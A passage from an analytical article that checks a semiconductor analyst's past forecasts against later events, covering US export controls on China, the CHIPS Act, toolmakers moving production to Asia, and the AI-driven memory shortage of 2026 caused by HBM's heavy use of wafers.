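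GlobalFoundries is harder to judge. Maire had said it would never need a second fab in New York and was wise to expand overseas. Electronics360 reported that the company's joint fab in France with STMicroelectronics then stalled. In June 2025, GlobalFoundries announced $16 billion of investment in the United States. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, attributed that summer's wave of US investment announcements to CHIPS Act subsidies and government pressure, so the company's plans are weak evidence that customers wanted more of its chips.

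Micron did not collapse. It announced $200 billion of American investment the same month, and by 2026 demand from AI had turned the memory glut into a shortage. Maire had written that hoping demand would outrun the new supply was "too risky a bet". His zero-sum argument assumed that total demand would stay roughly constant. He had admitted that this was least true of memory, where demand then grew enormously.

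The Chinese capacity he worried about still exists, though. The House Select Committee on the CCP said that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was making chips advanced enough to fall under the 2022 rules, but that Washington had left it off the Entity List. In October 2025 Chinese companies still held only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of the world memory market. The technology newsletter Stratechery has since warned that the three big memory makers may regret giving Chinese rivals an opportunity. Customers who turn to CXMT during a shortage may stay when supply recovers, and Micron would then face the price war Maire predicted, several years later than he expected.

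Maire concluded that the sanctions had done "exactly the opposite" of what Washington intended. That conclusion is unfair because the policy was aimed at advanced chips. The House committee found that China's output of advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020, while its share of older chips was rising.

He could have made a better case from CSIS's account of how the controls changed China's plans. Chinese companies that could not get advanced tools concentrated on older chips, and foreign companies then hesitated to invest in those chips for fear of Chinese overcapacity. CSIS thinks China would have expanded massively anyway, but the controls helped steer that expansion into GlobalFoundries' market.

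### Congress and the cows

In November 2024 the leaders of the House committee wrote to the five toolmakers asking about their sales to China. Maire gave the committee leaders his "Captain Obvious" award. When their report came out eleven months later, Maire wrote that Congress had finally woken up "long after cows are gone".

The committee found that five Chinese chipmakers on US government blacklists were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the toolmakers. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Washington blacklisted some of the five only in December 2024, after they had bought many of their tools. Non-American toolmakers increased their sales to blacklisted companies as Washington restricted American toolmakers, and in 2024 ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China.

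The report's main recommendation was to stop relying on lists of companies and adopt the countrywide ban on 300mm tools that McGuire also favours. Like the MATCH Act, the proposal would extend American rules to allied toolmakers if their governments refused to follow. The committee also wanted to bar fabs in any country from installing Chinese tools if they use American or allied ones.

The committee quoted toolmakers' own executives to show that the companies could bear the loss. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, had said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's Rick Wallace had said much the same. This is Maire's zero-sum argument from the toolmakers' side. If the world needs a fixed number of chips, a ban moves the fabs and most of the tool orders to other countries. The argument also suggests that the toolmakers needed China mainly to get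 through a bad year or two.

Maire was right that most of the machines had already gone to China. But those machines still need foreign parts and servicing, which later rules can restrict. Washington has also started restricting more companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department told toolmakers to stop shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review*.

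### Jobs in Singapore and Malaysia

Maire blamed the decline of American chipmaking on more than China. In March 2021, during the pandemic shortage, he attributed the country's dependence on foreign chips to long-term neglect and a financial system biased against building fabs. He thought fixing it would take much more than money. American fabs' share of the world's chip production fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2021, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

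Congress responded in 2022 with the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories and research in the United States. In May 2023 Maire accused toolmakers of hypocrisy for seeking money from the Act while moving work to Asia. He said Applied was shifting production from Texas to Singapore, and Lam from California and Oregon to Malaysia. He thought it "insanely stupid" to bring chipmaking home while sending toolmaking abroad.

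Trade figures support the charge that production moved. In 2016 the three American toolmakers' sales in China were only 1.1 times the value of US exports of chipmaking tools to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, so at least two thirds of those sales must have shipped from other countries. Maire attributed the move mainly to money, overlooking a clear example of sanctions backfiring. CSIS's industry sources said that much of the move began as a legal way around export controls, which at first covered only goods shipped from the United States.

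Toolmakers point to what they still build in the United States. In August 2025 Applied Materials (2025) announced a $200 million parts factory in Arizona, on top of more than $400 million it had invested in American manufacturing over five years. It was also supplying Texas Instruments with tools made in Austin. But $400 million is only about five days of Applied's revenue, and the announcement does not cover the jobs Applied moved abroad.

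The industry also argues that sales to China pay for research and that bans encourage China to develop competitors. CSIS accepts that controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools, but it doubts that any American concession would now change Beijing's mind.

### The CHIPS Act after 2024

Before the November 2024 election, Donald Trump called the Act a bad deal, and House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of repealing it but then backed away. Maire predicted that the new administration would cut back the Act but not end it. He thought Micron's Idaho fab was probably safe but its New York fab was "likely toast" because the state votes Democratic. In February 2025, he said foreign companies would probably lose out too.

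He was right about the Act as a whole. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the government stopped funding SMART USA, a research centre for digital models of chip factories, and that Natcast, the nonprofit that was to run the Act's national research centre, laid off staff. It also reported that the government awarded $210 million to the South Korean company Korea Zinc for a smelter in Tennessee. That award does not fit his forecast about foreign companies.

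The New York forecast has been wrong so far. Micron won a $6.2 billion award in December 2024, before Trump took office, and broke ground in upstate New York in January 2026. Chen reported in *Incentives out, tariffs in* that US officials used the ceremony to warn foreign rivals.

Maire's warning that money would not be enough has held up. Companies had postponed several subsidised fabs even before the final awards. Some blamed uncertainty about the funding and others a shortage of skilled workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The CHIPS Act last provided new money for incentives in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. A separate tax credit for chip manufacturing expires at the end of December, and Semiconductor Engineering reported that industry groups were urging Congress to extend it.

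## What does he say about AI demand and the chip cycle?

Micron escaped the price collapse that Maire had predicted because AI companies needed far more memory than he expected. In October 2023, he thought AI was too small to lift the rest of the chip industry. He later announced that the equipment cycle had turned negative, but that year became a record for toolmakers. Maire (2025) then wrote in *SEMICON West AZ* that AI demand "seems bottomless" and that the memory boom supporting it could be "huge but scary".

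### Why shortages turn into gluts

Demand for chips can change within months, but building a new fab takes years. In early 2026 Christopher Moore, a Micron vice-president, said the company had broken ground on a fab in Idaho three years earlier. The fab would open in mid-2027 and produce little until 2028, according to Tom's Guide. Chipmakers that all start building during the same shortage may therefore finish after it has ended.

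Shortages make demand harder to read because they encourage buyers to order strategically, according to Hedge Fund Alpha, an investors' publication. The chips then sit in stock at distributors and manufacturers, which hides how many chips people are really using. Hutcheson recalls that by the crash of 1985 the industry had built five times as many DRAM fabs as it needed, and that most of them opened that year.

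A glut can take just as long to clear. A fab has to run close to full to recover the cost of its machines, so managers who have idled part of one want to restart it as soon as orders improve. The extra output holds prices down. Memory makers also add supply without building new fabs, because each new generation of memory fits more bits of data on a wafer. If a new generation fits 20 per cent more, a company has to process 17 per cent fewer wafers to keep its total output of bits the same.

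### AI and everything else

Maire used both mechanisms in an October 2023 SemiWiki note about Micron. The memory slump had begun in spring 2022, and he expected it to last at least two years. He did not think AI would end it. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM was already scarce, but Maire thought memory makers would not move enough capacity to it to clear the glut in other memory. AI processors were scarce too, which limited HBM sales because buyers need a processor to attach it to.

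He saw no good reason to own Micron's shares and called its planned fabs in Idaho and New York "a distant dream". His timing was close to the worst possible. Lam dates the start of the DRAM recovery to the third quarter of 2023, according to *Lam Research September Quarter 2025 Results*, an investor forum's summary of the company's results. Micron's shares then cost about $70, and Fortune (2026) reported that they closed at $1,048.51 in June 2026.

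Maire's forecasts were more accurate in 2024. In late April he saw no recovery at Lam before 2025, though within days he judged that KLA had passed the bottom. In August he called AI the only bright spot in both logic and memory. In October ASML reported orders worth half of what investors had expected. According to City AM's *How ASML sparked a global chip stock sell off*, the company said every part of the market outside AI was recovering slowly.

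The next day Maire (2024), in *ASML surprise not a surprise (to us)*, divided the industry into "haves (AI) and have nots (everything else)". He wrote that HBM was a single-digit percentage of the memory market, and that Nvidia's AI chips used only the small, most advanced part of the world's capacity. In his view, investors had mistaken the success of these two products for the health of the whole industry. He thought a full recovery that rested on such a small part of the market would be difficult, "if not impossible". But he told readers to keep favouring Nvidia and HBM.

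ASML's results supported this account of 2024. The account was less useful as a forecast because it depended on AI staying small and on ordinary memory recovering only if people bought more phones and PCs.

On 23 December Maire wrote that consumer memory was slowing by more than AI memory was gaining. He also reported that HBM was sold out for 2025 and took up most of the capital spending, with close to zero going to NAND. He took the weak consumer sales as bad news for Micron. But a company that puts most of its capital spending into HBM adds little ordinary memory, so a shortage could develop even if consumer demand stayed weak. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) say in *Memory Mania* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been warning of the boom since late 2024, when Maire was still writing about weakness.

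In February 2025 he credited AI and HBM with driving KLA's leading-edge sales. Eleven days later, writing about Applied Materials, he still described memory as weak.

### How HBM uses up ordinary memory's wafers

HBM leaves less capacity for other memory because it uses more wafer per bit. Its chips need extra area for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one bad chip can spoil all the others stacked with it. Micron told investors in 2024 that its HBM3E used about three times as much wafer as DDR5, the ordinary memory in new PCs and servers, to produce the same number of bits on the same node.

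Suppose a company can make 100 units of ordinary DRAM from all its wafers. At three to one, moving wafers to HBM has this effect:

| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| 50% | 50 | 17 | 67 |

The last row is close to what happened at South Korea's SK Hynix, one of the three big producers. It now puts more than half of its DRAM wafers into HBM, according to the investment bank William Blair. The bank estimated gross margins of 55 to 65 per cent on HBM, compared with a historical 25 to 45 per cent on DRAM, so producers had a strong incentive to switch.

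The ratio also shows why HBM's small market share misled Maire. In February 2024 he put HBM at 5 per cent of the industry. If 5 per cent of all DRAM bits are HBM, HBM takes up about 14 per cent of the wafers. Maire (2024) came close to making this point that July in *SEMICON West*, remarking that HBM had "more impact than size dictates". By October he was again citing its small share as a reason to doubt a broad recovery.

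### The downturn that did not come

On 3 August 2025 Maire asked whether a pause in equipment spending was coming. Lam expected flat sales in the second half of the year, and Maire could not tell whether this was a peak, a pause or something else. Two weeks later, after Applied Materials' forecast, he was sure, and wrote that the cycle "had slowed to single digits" and had now "rolled over to negative".

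Applied's forecast was 5 per cent below its revenue a year earlier, according to Invezz (2025). TrendForce reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron had also already signalled caution about 2026. Maire's view was therefore common, although he stated it more firmly than the toolmakers did.

It was wrong for the industry as a whole. In *KLA Q3 FY2025 Results*, the company estimated that chipmakers spent $99 billion to $100 billion on wafer fabrication equipment in 2024. Two months after Maire's note, Lam raised its estimate for 2025 from about $105 billion to slightly more, because of extra HBM investment late in the year. It also expected strength in logic, DRAM and NAND in 2026. SEMI's broader count, which includes testing and packaging machines, rose 15 per cent in 2025 to about $135 billion.

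Equipment sales have kept growing since. *AI chip race lifts semiconductor equipment sales to record US$36.55bn* (Li, 2026) attributes the record in the first quarter of 2026 to investment in leading-edge logic, DRAM and advanced packaging for AI. SEMI forecasts sales of $165.9 billion for the whole year, up 23 per cent. In June, *Semiconductor Market Outlook* (Metodiev, 2026) reported that TechInsights had raised its growth forecast from 24 to 27 per cent.

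Maire saw a bad quarter at one company with its own troubles in China. A delay in TSMC's building schedule postpones an order but doesn't cancel it. His warning about China was sounder. In November 2025 Applied Materials said it expected spending on chipmaking equipment in China to fall in 2026, though AI-related memory investment would offset some of the loss, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025).

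### The shortage of 2026

This time Maire changed his mind quickly, by 12 October. That December Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand and expected shortages to last beyond 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

AI companies were buying more than his single-digit figure for HBM suggested. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were on course to raise their annual spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to about $650 billion in 2026. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 per cent of the world's output. Analysts cited by Fortune say servers' share of memory demand rose from around 30 per cent before the AI boom to between 60 and 70 per cent. Much of that demand is for ordinary DRAM, so AI left less memory for phones and PCs both by taking wafers for HBM and by competing for the remaining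 supply.

In February, *Memory’s $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) forecast memory revenue of $550 billion to $570 billion for 2026, up from $85 billion to $90 billion in 2023. That now looks low, because DRAM makers alone took in $154.73 billion in the second quarter, 59.5 per cent more than in the first, according to The Next Web's *Memory prices are slowing because buyers ran out of money*. If sales stayed at that level for the rest of the year, DRAM would bring in about $560 billion in 2026, without counting any NAND.

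Ordinary memory had been Maire's best example of a "have not". It became one of the industry's most profitable products because supply for consumers shrank, even though consumer demand had not recovered. In November Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supplies even at those prices. Micron's gross margin had reached 87 per cent, according to *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* (Sean, 2026).

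This is raising prices for consumers. In June 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) said smartphones and PCs were both under severe cost pressure. By 3 December 2026 it expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent over the year, and shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14 per cent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Tablet shipments fell 12.3 per cent year on year in the second quarter, which IDC blamed almost entirely on the memory shortage. These figures suggest that Maire, if anything, understated the effect when he said in October 2025 that AI "may distort chip industry dynamics".

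### What if AI spending slowed?

Most of this year's boom comes from higher prices. TechInsights expects chip revenue to rise by 110 per cent in 2026 but the number of chips sold to rise by only 11 per cent, so the average price would rise by about 89 per cent. Prices can fall much faster than a fab can be built or closed.

Because of the three-to-one ratio, each bit of HBM that AI companies stopped buying would then free enough wafer capacity for memory makers to produce three bits of ordinary DRAM. A company with half its wafers in HBM could in principle double its ordinary output without building new factories, though it would need time to switch production and find buyers. Phone and PC makers would welcome the supply, but they could not replace AI companies' spending at today's prices.

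Toolmakers could suffer even if memory output kept growing, because much of their revenue comes from additions to capacity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says memory fabs can add 20 to 30 per cent a year (Cooper, 2026, *‘DRAM Will Double or Triple From Here’*). If an industry that had been adding 25 per cent a year cut back to 10 per cent, it would still be expanding, but its orders for that expansion would fall by more than half. Toolmakers would keep their income from servicing and upgrading older machines. Maire found the memory boom "scary" at SEMICON West in October 2025, where an analyst at SEMI also named a slowdown in AI investment as the biggest risk to the equipment market.

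Some of the current demand may be stockpiling. In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) argues that OpenAI and other AI companies seem to be buying more memory than they need. According to Scientific American, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman have warned of a possible bubble, even though their companies are among the biggest buyers of computing power.

People who expect the boom to last think this cycle is different. According to Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon says that in the usual memory cycle, buyers order too much and new supply arrives as demand drops. He calls this one a demand cycle and sees no sign of a peak, because everyone he hears from is short of computing power. Chip analyst Claus Aasholm told the component distributor Fusion Worldwide that dot-com companies had no revenues, whereas today's demand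 and profits are real. TechInsights' *Beyond the Supercycle* (2025), published nine days after Maire's October note, describes a structural change in the memory market after years of underinvestment.

They have been right so far, and readers who stayed out of memory stocks because of Maire's scepticism missed large gains. But real demand does not prevent overbuilding. People were buying PCs in 1985, and the industry still built far too many DRAM fabs. Rasgon's demand cycle can become an ordinary supply cycle once high prices lead memory makers to add capacity, and the rise in equipment orders suggests that this is happening.

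Micron has been working on multi-year supply commitments, which could soften a fall if customers honour them. The effect of a slowdown would also depend on its timing, because Patel expects little real new supply before 2028. If AI companies cut spending before then, they would ease a severe shortage, but a cut once the new fabs were running would coincide with the extra output and leave memory makers in a much deeper slump.
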